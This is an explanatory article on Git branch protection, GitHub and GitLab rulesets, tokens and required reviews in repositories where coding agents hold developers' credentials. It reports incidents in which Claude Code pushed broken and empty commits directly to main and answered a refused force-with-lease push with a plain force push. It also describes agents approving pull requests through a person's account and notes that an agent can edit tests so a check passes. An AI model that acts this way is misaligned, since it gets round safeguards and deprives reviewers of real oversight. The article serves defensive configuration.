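# Protected branches, repository rulesets and administrator bypass when coding agents hold repository tokens

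## Branches, pushes, roles and tokens

Most software developers use Git to keep the history of their code. A Git repository holds a project's files and a record of every change to them, and websites such as GitHub and GitLab host repositories so that many people can work on the same one. The people in charge of a repository can mark one of its branches, usually the one they release from, as protected. The server then blocks certain changes to that branch, such as deleting it or adding code that no second person has approved. Some accounts may bypass these rules, and administrators may also change them.

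Coding agents have made those exceptions matter more. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read a project's files, edit them and run commands, often while the developer does something else. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. An agent needs access to the repository to publish its work, and when it runs on a developer's computer, it usually has the same access as the developer.

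### Commits, branches and pull requests

A commit is a snapshot of all the files in a repository at one moment, with a message, an author's name and a pointer to the commit before it. For example, the repository for a small shop's website might have three commits: A adds the home page, B adds a price list and C corrects a price. C points back to B and B to A, so Git can recover the whole history starting from C.

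A branch is a name that points to a commit, called the branch's head commit. In the shop's repository, `main` points to C. When a developer adds a fourth commit, Git moves the name to the new commit and leaves the other three unchanged. The name can also move to a commit whose history does not include C. This can remove B and C from the branch without changing either commit.

A Git commit is a snapshot of the files, and Git works out what a commit changed by comparing it with the previous snapshot. A developer's 2026 post on the Karakun blog describes what happened when the previous snapshot was missing. Claude Code had pushed a faulty commit and tried to undo it in a copy of the repository that contained only the latest snapshot. Git had nothing to compare that commit with, so it treated the commit as having created every file, and undoing it deleted them all. The agent pushed the result,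 which removed 151 files from the main branch of one repository and 723 from another. It later restored both from full copies.

Each developer works in a clone, a copy of the repository on their own computer with its own commits and branch names. Committing there changes nothing on the server. Fetching copies new commits down from the server. Pushing sends commits up and asks the server to move its branch to them. Suppose a developer cloned the repository when it had only commit A, and wrote commit D on top of A while colleagues pushed B and then C. The colleagues' pushes were fast-forward pushes, which only add commits on top of what the server already has. The server rejects an ordinary push of D because the developer's branch runs from A to D and lacks B and C. Normally the developer then fetches B and C, combines them with D and pushes again. The developer could instead force push, which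 replaces the server's version of the branch with their own and so drops B and C from it.

Pushing straight to `main` publishes a change immediately. Many teams prefer a pull request (called a merge request on GitLab). The developer pushes D to a second branch and proposes adding it to `main`. Colleagues read the differences and submit reviews that approve the change, request corrections or only comment. Automated tests report their results on the same page. Then somebody merges the pull request, and the server adds the change to `main`. A merge is therefore also a write to `main`, and the server checks whether the requesting account is allowed to make it.

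### What each role may do

On GitHub, what an account can do in a repository depends first on its role there. For years, an organization (an account through which a company or project owns repositories) could assign only the read, write and admin roles. Someone who only needed to sort bug reports therefore had to be given permission to change the code too. GitHub's *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (2019) added the triage and maintain roles to fix this. The table condenses a much longer one in GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*.

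| Role | Code | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Copy the code, propose changes from a separate copy, comment in reviews | View rulesets (GitHub's newer kind of protection rule), change nothing |
| Triage | As for read; also label, assign and close issues and pull requests | Change nothing |
| Write | Push, merge pull requests, give approvals that count, edit automated workflows | Manage the secrets and variables that workflows use |
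| Maintain | As for write; also push to branches under GitHub's older kind of protection | Edit the description, choose the permitted ways of merging |
| Admin | As for maintain; also merge into protected branches without an approving review | Everything, including access, protection rules, the default branch and deletion |
| Organization owner | As for admin, in every repository of the organization | As for admin, plus policies for the whole organization |

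The write role is in the middle of GitHub's repository roles, but it lets an account approve and merge other people's pull requests. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the account can also set the result of any status check, the pass-or-fail mark that an automated test leaves on a commit, unless the protection rule accepts that mark only from a specific app. Only administrators can edit or delete protection rules. That excludes both the write role and the maintain role, which GitHub recommends for project managers who should stay away from sensitive or destructive actions.

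Organizations on GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan can define custom roles that include permission to bypass branch protection, so an account may have that power without being an administrator. The five roles apply only to repositories that an organization owns. In a repository under a personal account, the owner has an administrator's powers, which is the situation of nearly everyone who works alone.

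### Credentials and the accounts behind them

A program needs a credential to use one of these roles. GitHub no longer accepts account passwords for Git operations. A push over HTTPS uses a token, which is a secret string that lets a program act as an account or app, and a push over SSH uses a cryptographic key. As of March 2023, GitHub also required everyone who contributes code on its site to have a second factor, such as a code from a phone. It asks for this factor at sign-in, but not each time a program presents a token.

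Many developers get their first token without noticing, when they log in to GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`. According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, the tool opens a browser where the person approves the login, then saves the resulting token in the operating system's credential store, or in a plain text file if it finds no such store. Later commands use that token without asking again. `gh` also accepts a token from an environment variable, a named value that a running program passes on to the programs it starts. The browser login yields an OAuth token, the kind a person grants to an application. Microsoft's *What are GitHub Apps?* states that such a token identifies the application as the person who granted it.

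The private half of an SSH key stays on the developer's computer, and the public half is stored in the developer's GitHub account, so GitHub treats a push made with that key as a push by that account. A deploy key is an SSH key that an administrator attaches to a single repository rather than to a person's account. Anyone who has the private half can use it, even after leaving the organization.

Personal access tokens are strings that a person creates by hand for scripts and other programs. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token can do only what its owner can do, less whatever its settings exclude. A token with the setting for administering an organization therefore cannot administer one if its owner cannot, while a token with broad settings that belongs to an administrator carries administrator powers.

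A classic personal access token has coarse scopes and reaches every repository its owner can reach, including personal ones. When GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens, it noted that classic ones left an organization's administrators no control over their use. A fine-grained token works only on the repositories of one person or organization, and its creator can limit it to a single repository. It also has separate permissions for different tasks, so an administrator can create a token that can write code but has no access to repository administration. Organization owners can require their approval before a fine-grained token is used, and they can now block classic tokens. Classic tokens remain in use partly because fine-grained ones still have gaps. For example, an outside collaborator cannot use a fine-grained token on an organization's repository.

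A GitHub App is registered software that people install on chosen repositories with chosen permissions. When an app uses an installation token, it acts as itself, and its activity appears under its own name. When it uses a user access token, it acts for a person who has authorized it, and its activity appears under that person's name. It can then do only what both the person and the app are permitted to do. Comments made this way still show the app's badge on the person's picture, and the audit log names the person as the actor but records that the request came through an app.

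The last credential is the GitHub Actions token. GitHub Actions runs automated workflows such as tests, and GitHub creates a new token at the start of each job. Each token is an installation token for GitHub's own Actions app and works only in the repository that contains the workflow.

The lifetimes below come from GitHub's reference on credential types.

| Credential | Whose name the server records | Lifetime |
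|---|---|---|
| Command-line login | The person who logged in | Long, unless the login yields an expiring token |
| SSH key of a user | The person whose account has the public half | Long; GitHub deletes it after a year without use |
| Classic personal access token | The person who created it | Long; GitHub revokes it after a year without use |
| Fine-grained personal access token | The person who created it | Up to a year, or no end date |
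| App's user access token | The person who authorized the app | 8 hours |
| App's installation token | The app | 1 hour |
| Workflow token | The GitHub Actions app | Until the job ends |

### How an agent comes to act as a developer

On a developer's own computer, an agent typically ends up with the developer's account without anyone deciding that it should. The developer logged in to `gh` or set up an SSH key long ago. Claude Code runs as the same user, so when it starts `git` or `gh`, those tools use the stored credentials. Anthropic's *Best practices* encourages this arrangement for convenience, advising GitHub users to install `gh` because Claude knows how to open issues and pull requests with it.

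Developers can configure Claude Code's sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent's shell commands, to hide chosen credential files and environment variables from those commands. But the sandbox is off by default, and commands that the developer exempts from it run with the developer's full access. OpenClaw agents also inherit an identity by default. An agent without its own GitHub setting uses the system-wide identity.

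An agent can instead act under its own GitHub identity. Anthropic's *Work with GitHub* describes a service in which Claude takes requests from a message thread and opens pull requests this way. On a developer's laptop, an agent has its own account or app only if someone sets one up.

A commit's author name does not show which credential was used to push it. Git takes the name from a setting on the local machine, while the server decides what to allow from the credential. By default, Claude Code's commits carry the developer's name and an extra line crediting Claude as co-author. Tietze (2025), in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, argues that the agent should be the author when the developer did not come up with the changes. Coder's instructions for an agent tool named Shux have users add "(Agent)" to the author's name in one step and set up the GitHub login in another. Such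 labels help colleagues who read the history later, but they do not affect permissions. A push with an administrator's token has an administrator's rights even if the commit's author is "Your Name (Agent)".

The developer on the Karakun blog wrote, "The agent pushes with my credentials, so the server sees me." This problem predates agents. *Classic token*, a setup note for a tool that runs in GitHub workflows, warns that a personal token stored in a repository's secrets would let another maintainer impersonate its owner. An agent, though, uses the account all day and may push something the owner has not read.

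GitHub can identify the account or app making a request and determine what it may do from its role and the token's settings. When an agent shares the account owner's credential, the credential doesn't show which of them composed the request. Branch protection rules apply to accounts, and some accounts can bypass or change them. How much protection remains when an agent works through one of those accounts, and what limits should an agent have when it gets its own account?

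## Blocking force pushes and branch deletion

The oldest branch protections keep a branch from losing commits that are already on the server. When force pushes are blocked, the server accepts only fast-forward pushes to the branch. When deletion is blocked, it refuses any request to delete the branch. Neither block checks the contents of new commits.

### How a branch loses commits

According to Git's manual for pushing, moving a branch from one commit to another is a fast-forward if and only if the new commit is a descendant of the old one. In the shop's repository, the server's `main` is at C, and one developer has written D on top of A. When Git follows the pointers back from D, it finds only A, so moving `main` from C to D is not a fast-forward. A force push moves `main` to D anyway. Colleagues who clone the repository afterwards get neither the price list nor the correction, and they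 build their own work on D.

If the developer first merges C into their own branch, Git creates a merge commit, E, whose parents are C and D. Because C is an ancestor of E, Git accepts an ordinary push.

The developer's own copy of Git usually runs this test before sending anything, but the force option switches it off. A firm rule therefore has to run on the server, where the person pushing cannot switch it off. For people who run their own Git server, Git's configuration manual describes a setting that makes the server refuse every update that is not a fast-forward, including forced ones.

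Deleting a branch removes the name but leaves the commits, at least for a while. If `main` is the only branch that leads to C, later clones include none of the three commits, and Git's routine clean-up can eventually discard them. If a release branch also contains C, only the name is lost. Replacing a branch's history requires the force option, but a plain Git server accepts a deletion without it unless the server's owner has forbidden deletions in a separate setting. Jan Krüger, who wrote the change that added this setting, pointed out that it also closes a gap in the block on force pushes, because otherwise somebody could delete a branch and create it again at a different commit.

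### GitHub's defaults and the administrator question

GitHub's *Protected branches and required status checks* announced the feature, noting that "it's all too easy to force push to the wrong branch" and overwrite a colleague's changes. Administrators could disable force pushes on chosen branches and require tests to pass before a merge. In December 2019 GitHub added options to allow force pushes or deletions on a branch while keeping its other protections. At first, allowing force pushes on a branch allowed them for everyone who could push to it. GitHub's *Specify who can force push to a repository* (2021) announced that administrators could name people and teams instead, for example when a single automated process needs to rewrite a branch.

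Classic branch protection rules, GitHub's older kind, block force pushes and branch deletion by default. A repository has no such rule until somebody creates one, and in private repositories GitHub offers them only on paid plans. An administrator can allow force pushes for everyone with at least the write role or only for chosen accounts. Deletion can't be limited to chosen accounts, so once an administrator allows it, anyone with the write role can delete the branch unless it is also locked, which makes it read-only. GitHub warns that a force push can point a branch to commits that nobody approved in a pull request, so allowing force pushes can also weaken reviews.

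It is less clear whether the blocks apply to administrators. *About protected branches* states that, by default, a rule's restrictions do not apply to administrators or to custom roles with permission to bypass branch protection. If that exemption includes force pushes, an agent with an administrator's token could replace `main` despite the rule.

The default exemption for administrators covers a branch protection rule's pull-request and test requirements but not its block on force pushes. This follows from the order of the settings in GitHub's *Managing a branch protection rule*. The option "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" comes after the requirements for pull requests, tests and signed commits, and the option to allow force pushes comes below it, under the heading "Rules applied to everyone including administrators". The 2021 announcement fits this reading, because it described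 the earlier options as allowing force pushes for everyone or no one, administrators included. The option for deletions comes directly after the one for force pushes, so the same reading very probably holds for it, though GitHub does not explicitly address administrators there.

By default, a force push to a branch under a classic rule fails even when it comes from an administrator. The administrator can still edit the rule to allow the push, and so can an agent whose token has permission to edit it.

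Rulesets, GitHub's newer kind of rule, handle force pushes and branch deletion differently from protected branches. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* lists both blocks as on by default, and a ruleset's owner can name accounts that may bypass them. Administrators have no exemption unless they are named. Without one, they cannot rename the default branch when a ruleset blocks force pushes.

### GitLab's settings

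GitLab protects a new project's default branch automatically, which blocks force pushes to it. According to GitLab's *Protected branches*, each protected branch has one setting for who may merge into it and another, "Allowed to push and merge", for who may also push to it directly. A separate setting, off by default, lets everyone who can push to the branch force push as well. GitHub lets an administrator limit force pushes to named accounts, so five people could have permission to push and only one of them to force push.

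The direct-push setting is the one most likely to surprise a team that has given an agent a maintainer's account. In the GitLab feature request *Default Protected Branches*, a customer objected that default protection still let maintainers push straight to the default branch. The customer wanted developers and maintainers to be able to merge, but nobody to push directly. GitLab's current settings allow this, and for production branches GitLab recommends a stricter version in which only maintainers can merge and nobody can push. It advises choosing "No one" explicitly. Its documentation describes an empty setting as blocking all pushes in one place and as not restricting them in another.

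On GitLab, nobody can delete a protected branch with Git commands, but maintainers and owners can delete one through the website or the programming interface (API). The website requires them to type the branch's name to confirm, but an agent with a maintainer's token and access to the API can delete the branch without this step. *Restrict protected branch deletion to Owners / No One*, another GitLab feature request, proposes removing maintainers' ability to delete protected branches.

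GitLab administrators, who run a whole GitLab installation, were once exempt from push restrictions on protected branches. In GitLab's *Please disable default where administrators can force push to protected branches*, filed around version 14.5, a user complained about this exemption and said the settings screen did not make it clear. Since version 16.0, administrators have needed the same permission to push as everyone else, according to an older edition of GitLab's *Protected branches*.

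| | GitHub classic rule | GitHub ruleset | GitLab protected branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection at the start | None until an administrator adds a rule | None until somebody adds a ruleset | On for the default branch |
| Who can force push by default | Nobody, including administrators | Accounts that the ruleset lets through | Nobody |
| Who can delete the branch by default | Nobody, very probably including administrators | Accounts that the ruleset lets through | Nobody with Git commands; maintainers and owners through the website or API |
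| Who can force push once someone allows it | Everyone with the write role, or chosen accounts | Everyone who can push | Everyone who can push |

### A test that pushed to two main branches

An accident that the Karakun blog reported in August 2026 damaged the main branches of two repositories without a force push or a branch deletion. The developer had asked Claude Code to write a script to clean up a YAML build configuration file, but the script had a bug and produced invalid YAML. Claude wrote a test that loaded the script, and loading it was enough to start its real work. The script cloned two repositories, wrote the invalid configuration into both and pushed straight to their main branches. Claude noticed when the build failed, and its attempt to undo the commits emptied both branches.

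All of these pushes were fast-forwards. The script added a commit with the broken configuration on top of a repository's head commit, and the failed repair added a commit with no files on top of that one. Each new commit descended from the previous head, so a server that blocks force pushes would have accepted both. A block on branch deletion would not have applied either, because Claude deleted the files but left the branch and its whole history in place.

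Claude Code's own checks did not catch the problem. The developer was running it in a mode where a classifier decides whether each shell command is safe, and loading a script, undoing a commit and pushing each look ordinary on their own. For the repair, Claude had used an option that let it inspect the result before committing, but it committed without doing so.

A rule requiring pull requests would have blocked the direct pushes. Karakun's developer argues that even pull requests merged automatically after passing tests would have been enough, since neither the invalid configuration nor the empty repository would have passed. That is plausible for those two errors if the tests fail when the files are missing, but the developer did not try it on the original repositories.

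Whether a pull-request requirement would have stopped the agent also depends on the account it used. The branches belonged to the developer's personal projects, where the owner counts as an administrator, and the agent pushed with the owner's credentials. A classic rule exempts administrators from the pull-request requirement by default, so it would have accepted the pushes. To stop them, the developer would also have had to tick the option that ends the exemption, or use a ruleset that did not let the owner's account through. The blocks on force pushes and branch deletion apply to administrators by default, but they would not have stopped these pushes.

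The developer had left the branches unprotected on purpose, because nobody else pushed to them and small changes were quicker without a pull request. They have since stopped letting agents push directly to `main` and tested written instructions and a local check on pushes as further safeguards.

### The refused push and what a lease checks

Two weeks later, in another repository, Claude did force push. It had amended a commit, replacing the latest commit with a corrected version. The corrected version does not descend from the original, so publishing it over the original requires a force push. Claude first tried `--force-with-lease`, which replaces the server's branch only if that branch is still where the person pushing expects it to be. Git rejected the push because its information about the server was out of date. Claude immediately retried with a plain force push, which has no such condition,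 and it succeeded. The push replaced only Claude's own commit, so nobody lost any work.

The developer thinks Claude should have taken the refusal as a signal to stop and look at the server before trying again. A server-side block on force pushes would also have refused the second attempt, but only if it covered that branch. Teams commonly leave working branches open to force pushes so that people can amend their commits.

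The lease is weaker than its name suggests. A person can specify the commit they expect to find on the server, but the usual form omits it, so Git relies on the clone's record of where the server's branch was when the two were last in contact. In the shop's repository, the developer's clone still records `main` at A, but the server has moved on to C, so Git refuses to replace B and C with D.

If the developer fetches before pushing, the clone receives B and C and its record of the server's `main` moves to C, but the developer's own branch still runs from A to D. When the developer pushes with a lease, Git finds C both in the record and on the server, so it allows the push. `main` then contains only A and D, as it would after a plain force push. Karakun's developer, who had assumed that the lease was safe, tested it after a fetch and saw the push discard two commits.

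The person pushing may not know that a fetch has happened, because code editors and scripts often fetch in the background and an agent may fetch while it investigates a problem. Git's manual warns that background fetches "trivially" defeat the lease. In 2020, Git developer Johannes Schindelin described a case without an agent in which a person amends some commits, fetches by mistake and pushes with a lease, overwriting a colleague's edits that are in the clone but not in the local branch. Because the push succeeds, the person has no reason to look for the lost edits.

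Srinidhi Kaushik proposed a second option that year, `--force-if-includes`, to go with the lease. A clone keeps a reflog, which lists the commits that each of its branches has pointed to. The new option checks whether any commit in the pushed branch's reflog is, or leads back to, the server's latest known commit. The reflog for the developer's `main` holds A and D, and neither leads back to C, so Git refuses the push even after a fetch. If the developer merges C or moves D on top of it, the reflog gains a commit that leads back to C and the push can go ahead.

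The added check does nothing without a lease or when the lease names an exact commit, which is already a stricter condition. It also tests only whether the branch once included C, so a developer who merged C and later removed it would pass, since Git treats the removal as deliberate. Most importantly, the person or agent pushing chooses whether to use either option, and Claude went from a lease to a plain force push in one step. A block on the server applies whichever options they choose.

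### Getting lost work back

An ordinary push of bad content leaves the branch's history intact, so C is still there behind F and G, and anyone with a full clone can put C's files into a new commit and push it. Restoring the files does not undo what other systems did in the meantime. One of Claude's deletion commits had started a production deployment on Vercel, a web hosting service. The build failed, so the previous version of the site stayed up, which the developer attributed to luck.

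A force push is harder to notice, because the branch is still there and looks normal. B and C are no longer on `main`, but they still exist in the clones of the colleagues who wrote or fetched them. One of those colleagues can merge C with D and push the result. This works even if the server blocks force pushes, because the merge commit descends from D and the push is a fast-forward. If the commits were lost because a fetch defeated the `--force-with-lease` check, the clone that made the force push also has B and C, at least until Git garbage-collects them. The commits most at risk are those that remained only on the server, such as work that an agent pushed from a temporary clone and then deleted locally.

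After a branch is deleted, someone whose clone contains its head commit can push it again under the old name, if the repository's rules let them create the branch. Krüger also mentions undoing a deletion through the server's reflog, but this requires administrative access to the server, which customers of GitHub's and GitLab's hosted services do not have.

### Branches that the pattern leaves out

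These protections apply only to branches whose names match a rule. GitHub's *Updates to protected branches* (2018) introduced rules that cover several branches at once, which administrators write with an asterisk as a wildcard. In classic rules the asterisk does not match a slash, so `release*` covers `release-2` but not `release/2`. The pattern `*`, which GitHub suggests for all current and future branches, therefore misses every name with a slash in it. GitLab's asterisk does match slashes, so `*gitlab*` covers `master/gitlab/production`. GitLab's patterns are case-sensitive, so a rule for `dev` does not protect `Dev`.

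Overlapping rules can also allow force pushes that one of the rules forbids. On GitHub, only one classic rule applies to a branch. A rule with the branch's exact name takes precedence over wildcard rules, and among wildcard rules the oldest applies. An exact rule for `release-2` that allows force pushes therefore overrides a stricter rule for `release*`. GitLab considers every matching rule and, for pushes, merges and force pushes, applies the most permissive. GitLab's *Protection rules and permissions* gives the example of a group, GitLab's counterpart to an organization, that forbids force pushes to `main` in all its projects. A project maintainer cannot edit that rule but can override it by adding another that allows force pushes. An agent with a maintainer's full access could also add such a rule.

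Renaming a branch might also take it outside a pattern. When organization or enterprise rulesets cover a branch, a repository administrator can rename it only if every one of those rules also covers the new name, according to GitHub's *Repository rulesets user bypass and branch renaming* (2026). Otherwise an administrator at the organization or enterprise level has to rename it.

Most working branches match no rule, usually by design. An agent with the write role can force push to them, delete them and merge one into another without anyone's approval. On a branch that only the agent uses, it can lose only its own work, but if a colleague has also pushed there, the server will accept a careless force push that drops the colleague's commits.

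## Required reviews and required status checks

Blocking force pushes and deletion protects the commits already on a branch but doesn't restrict new ones. Two further rules set conditions for merging a pull request. A required review sets the number of approvals it needs, and a required status check names an automated test that must report success.

### What an approval and a check record

When a reviewer approves a pull request, GitHub records the approval with the reviewer's account, the head commit at that moment and the time. For a status check, GitHub records its name, the app or account that reported it, the commit it ran on, the result, and when it started and finished. GitHub does not let the account that opened a pull request approve it.

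GitHub records the same approval whether a reviewer reads every line or glances at the page. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a case at Bashi AI, the London startup where Manji is technical lead. One of his engineers approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", that a misleading figure be corrected. GitHub stored two ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged through Manji's account before anyone had made the correction. Manji recommends putting such conditions in a request for changes, which blocks the merge. An approval also doesn't show whether a person submitted it. Agents at Bashi AI submitted approvals through Manji's account, and GitHub recorded them as his.

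Both records include a commit and a time, so a team can check afterwards whether a merge met the rules. Manji's version of this check uses the pull request's final head commit. An account other than the author's must have approved that commit before the merge, and the approval must be that reviewer's latest review and still stand. The last run of the required test to start on that commit before the merge must also have finished successfully before the merge. A merge fails this check if its only approval was for an earlier commit or if the test passed only after the merge.

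### A late push

Suppose an agent works on the shop's website under the developer's account. `main` is at commit C, and the agent opens a pull request with one new commit, P, which adds a delivery charge. The shop requires one approval and a passing check named `test`.

| Time | Event | Approval | `test` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent pushes P and opens the pull request | None | Running on P |
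| 10:05 | The test finishes | None | Passed on P |
| 10:30 | A colleague reads the change and approves it | Names P | Passed on P |
| 10:40 | The agent pushes Q, which changes the charge for large orders | Names P | Running on Q |
| 10:45 | The test finishes | Names P | Passed on Q |

At 10:30 the pull request is ready to merge. Pushing Q blocks the merge for five minutes, because GitHub looks for the check on the head commit and Q has no result yet. At 10:45 the test has passed on Q. The only approval is still for P, but GitHub counts it by default. Anyone with the write role, including the agent, can merge a commit that no second person has read.

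An administrator can prevent this by having GitHub dismiss stale approvals, which are approvals given before a later push changed the code. With that setting on, GitHub dismisses the colleague's approval at 10:40 and the colleague has to look again. The approval stays in the pull request's history, marked as dismissed.

The setting makes more work for reviewers. Over 2.7 weeks in September and October 2026, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of the 332 pull requests that Manji examined. In 51 cases someone had rewritten the branch, so it no longer contained the approved commit. In 29 the new commit only brought in the latest `main`, and in the other 26 someone had added new commits on top of the approved one. Reviewers approved 83 of the 84 pull requests again before the merge. One engineer described re-approving an unchanged diff as "close to zero effort", but a reviewer who re-approves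 without effort may also miss a diff that contains something new.

Dismissal does not help when the reviewer makes the late change. The colleague, or an agent using the colleague's account, could push Q to fix a mistake and then approve the pull request. Because the colleague did not open it, the approval counts even if nobody else has looked at Q. A GitHub option requires someone other than the last person to push to approve the most recent push. Teams can also use it in place of dismissal, to keep older approvals while getting a second look at the latest change. Manji recommends the option, though Bashi AI had not switched it on. He had not tested whether GitHub also requires a new approval when the last push only brought in the latest `main`.

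### Code owners and the power to dismiss a review

An ordinary approval requirement accepts any reviewer with the write role, whichever files the pull request changes. A CODEOWNERS file assigns people or teams to path patterns. When a pull request changes a matching file, GitHub asks its owners for a review, and a protection rule can require one of them to approve. GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the branch that would receive the change, so a pull request cannot change its own reviewers by editing the file. Once merged, the edit applies to later pull requests, so CODEOWNERS needs an owner too.

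*Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) found a CODEOWNERS file in 675 of the 10,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Thirty of those files had errors that made them unreadable to the researchers' tool. Of the other 645, 40% had a single rule, and the most common pattern was an asterisk, which gives every file the same owners. Only 14 files had a rule specifically for the folder `/.github/workflows/`, which holds automated workflows, and 16 had one for the CODEOWNERS file itself, though broader rules cover both in many other projects. Owners took part in only a moderate share of the pull requests that touched their files. A CODEOWNERS file only requests a review, so projects that want to guarantee one also need the protection rule.

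GitHub's permission to open pull requests includes permission to review them, so an agent with its own account can submit approvals. Manji proposes a CODEOWNERS file that lists only people and a rule requiring a code owner's approval. The agent could still comment and review, but its approval would not satisfy the rule. He has not tried this yet, and it would not stop an agent that uses a code owner's account.

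Where reviews are required, a reviewer who requests changes blocks the merge until they approve or somebody dismisses the review. According to the newsletter Main Branch, anyone with write access could dismiss a blocking review until GitHub added a control to repository rulesets in 2026. A ruleset can now name the users, teams or apps that may dismiss reviews, and nobody else sees the dismiss button. Classic branch protection already had a similar setting for organization-owned repositories. Without such a list, an agent with the write role could dismiss a colleague's objection and merge the pull request on somebody else's approval.

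### The merge queue

A pull request can pass its tests and still break `main`. Suppose one pull request renames the function that calculates an online shop's prices, and another adds a page that calls the function by its old name. Each passes its tests against the version of `main` that existed at its last push. Git can merge both without a conflict because they change different lines, but whichever merges second breaks the site.

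Administrators can require a branch to be up to date before it merges. If the branch is behind, the developer brings in the latest `main` and the tests run again. On a busy repository, developers end up racing to merge, because each merge puts every other pull request out of date. The update also creates a new head commit, which caused the 29 dismissals at Bashi AI in which the reviewers' colleagues had written nothing new.

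A merge queue tests a pull request combined with the current `main` without changing the pull request's branch. When someone adds an approved pull request to the queue, GitHub builds a temporary branch from `main`, the pull requests ahead in the queue and the new one. It runs the required checks on that branch. If they pass, GitHub merges the tested result into `main`. If they fail, GitHub removes the pull request from the queue and retests the ones behind it without it. GitLab calls the same feature a merge train.

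The queue would catch the renamed function if a test loads the new page, but it adds no human review. Each colleague has read one of the two changes, and perhaps nobody has read them together.

### What a passing check leaves open

A required check can satisfy the rule without having tested anything. GitHub accepts a check that was skipped because its job did not run, or one that finished as neutral because the program reporting it neither passed nor failed the change. This lets a team skip slow tests for documentation changes, but it can also hide a failure. Many teams split their tests into several jobs and require only a final job that depends on all of them. By default, GitHub Actions skips a job if one it depends on has failed, so the final job is skipped and the pull request can merge despite the failed test. A team can prevent this by setting the final job to run in every case and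 report failures. GitLab treats a skipped run as a pass only if the project has chosen that setting.

The pull request may also change the tests used to check it. Test and workflow files are ordinary files in the repository, and GitHub normally runs the versions in the pull request. If an agent's new delivery charge makes a test fail, the agent can correct the calculation, change the total that the test expects, or edit the workflow so that it runs fewer tests. The check passes under the same name in all three cases. Changing a test is often legitimate, since the expected total should change when the shop changes its prices, so a program cannot simply forbid it and somebody has to decide whether the new total is right.

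Unreliable tests are another problem. At Bashi AI, an engineer reviewing an agent-built pull request ran one of its tests five times, and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automated run. The engineer called the earlier pass "green by luck", and the agent's side of the team fixed the problem before the merge.

Teams can protect their tests by assigning code owners to workflow files and test files, so that a chosen person must approve any change to how the tests run or what they expect. Organizations can also use a ruleset to require a workflow. The workflow file then comes from a repository the organization chooses, so pull requests in other repositories cannot edit it. The workflow still runs the pull request's code, and if the tests are stored with that code, the pull request can change what they expect. A required workflow therefore works best with code owners for the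 tests, or with tests kept outside the repository.

Accepting a check only from a chosen app stops other accounts from reporting a false result. It does not help when the chosen app is GitHub Actions and the pull request has changed the workflow that Actions runs. By default, GitHub runs no workflows on a pull request from its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, until someone with write access approves the run.

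### Who counts as a reviewer

On 1 September 2026, GitHub made it possible for Copilot, its AI assistant, to approve pull requests. Before then, most teams could assume that an approval under GitHub's own rules came from a colleague or from an app that someone had set up for the purpose. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes two separate features. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, which does not count toward any requirement. If an administrator turns on approvals, Copilot can also submit an approval that counts toward the required number.

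Copilot approvals are off by default. An enterprise can forbid them or leave the choice to its organizations, and an organization can do the same for its repositories. A repository's administrators can limit them to certain file paths, so Copilot could, for example, approve changes to documentation but not to payment code. New commits dismiss Copilot's approval as they would a person's, and someone can then request another review.

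The effect depends on how many approvals are required. Suppose a team requires one and has enabled Copilot's approvals for every path. An agent opens a pull request under its developer's account, Copilot approves it, the tests pass and the agent merges it. Every rule has worked as configured and the record shows two different accounts, but no person may have read the code. If the team required two approvals, Copilot could supply only one, and the other would have to come from a different account. Requiring a code owner's approval would also bring a person back into the review, provided that an agent is not in practice using the owner's account.

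GitHub does not let the person who asks Copilot cloud agent to create a pull request approve it. Otherwise a developer could ask for a change and then approve it alone, because GitHub records Copilot as the author of the commits. The same rule applies to automations, which start the agent on a schedule or after an event. GitHub attributes their pull requests to the person who created the automation, so that person cannot approve them.

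A rule against developers approving work they asked an agent to do is needed only when the agent has its own identity. When an agent opens a pull request with a developer's credentials, GitHub already treats the developer as the author and blocks their approval. When a company installs another vendor's agent as a separate app, GitHub treats the app as the author and may not record who asked for the work. The developer can then approve the pull request as they would a colleague's. A separate account makes the agent's work easier to identify, but it can also reduce the number of people involved in a change from two to one.

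GitHub's September announcement does not address whether Copilot's approval counts on a pull request that Copilot cloud agent wrote. By default, Copilot code review already checks the agent's work before the agent finishes, so a later approval from the same reviewer would add little independent scrutiny.

### What human review of agent code is worth

The case for requiring a person's approval would be stronger if people reviewed agents' code carefully. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only by other agents, and people visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

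The difference was much smaller in repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, where human participation was visible on 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. The kind of participation differed more. Among pull requests with any review, 25% of those written by people had only human reviewers, compared with 8% of those written by agents. About a quarter of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on the people's.

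These numbers are weak evidence about required reviews. The researchers counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer had read and approved it silently. They also did not separate repositories that require approval from those that do not, or control for the size of the changes. The study shows that much agent code goes into public projects with no visible human judgement, but not that people who must approve such code fail to read it.

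Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* that most changes no longer need human review. He considers the usual reasons for reviewing code, which are to find defects, keep a consistent style, and spread knowledge and awareness among colleagues. He cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues at Microsoft, which concluded that reviews rarely catch deep errors in logic. An agent can consult the whole file, its history and its tests, run the code and propose a fix, at any hour. He puts human review at 10 to 15% of developers' working time at large organizations.

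Monperrus is especially critical of teams that let agents write code but require people to approve it. Agents can produce hundreds of plausible lines with subtle errors, so reviewers approve because the code looks right and the tests pass. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so the queue grows and each review gets less time. He proposes that an independent agent review most changes, and that people decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable.

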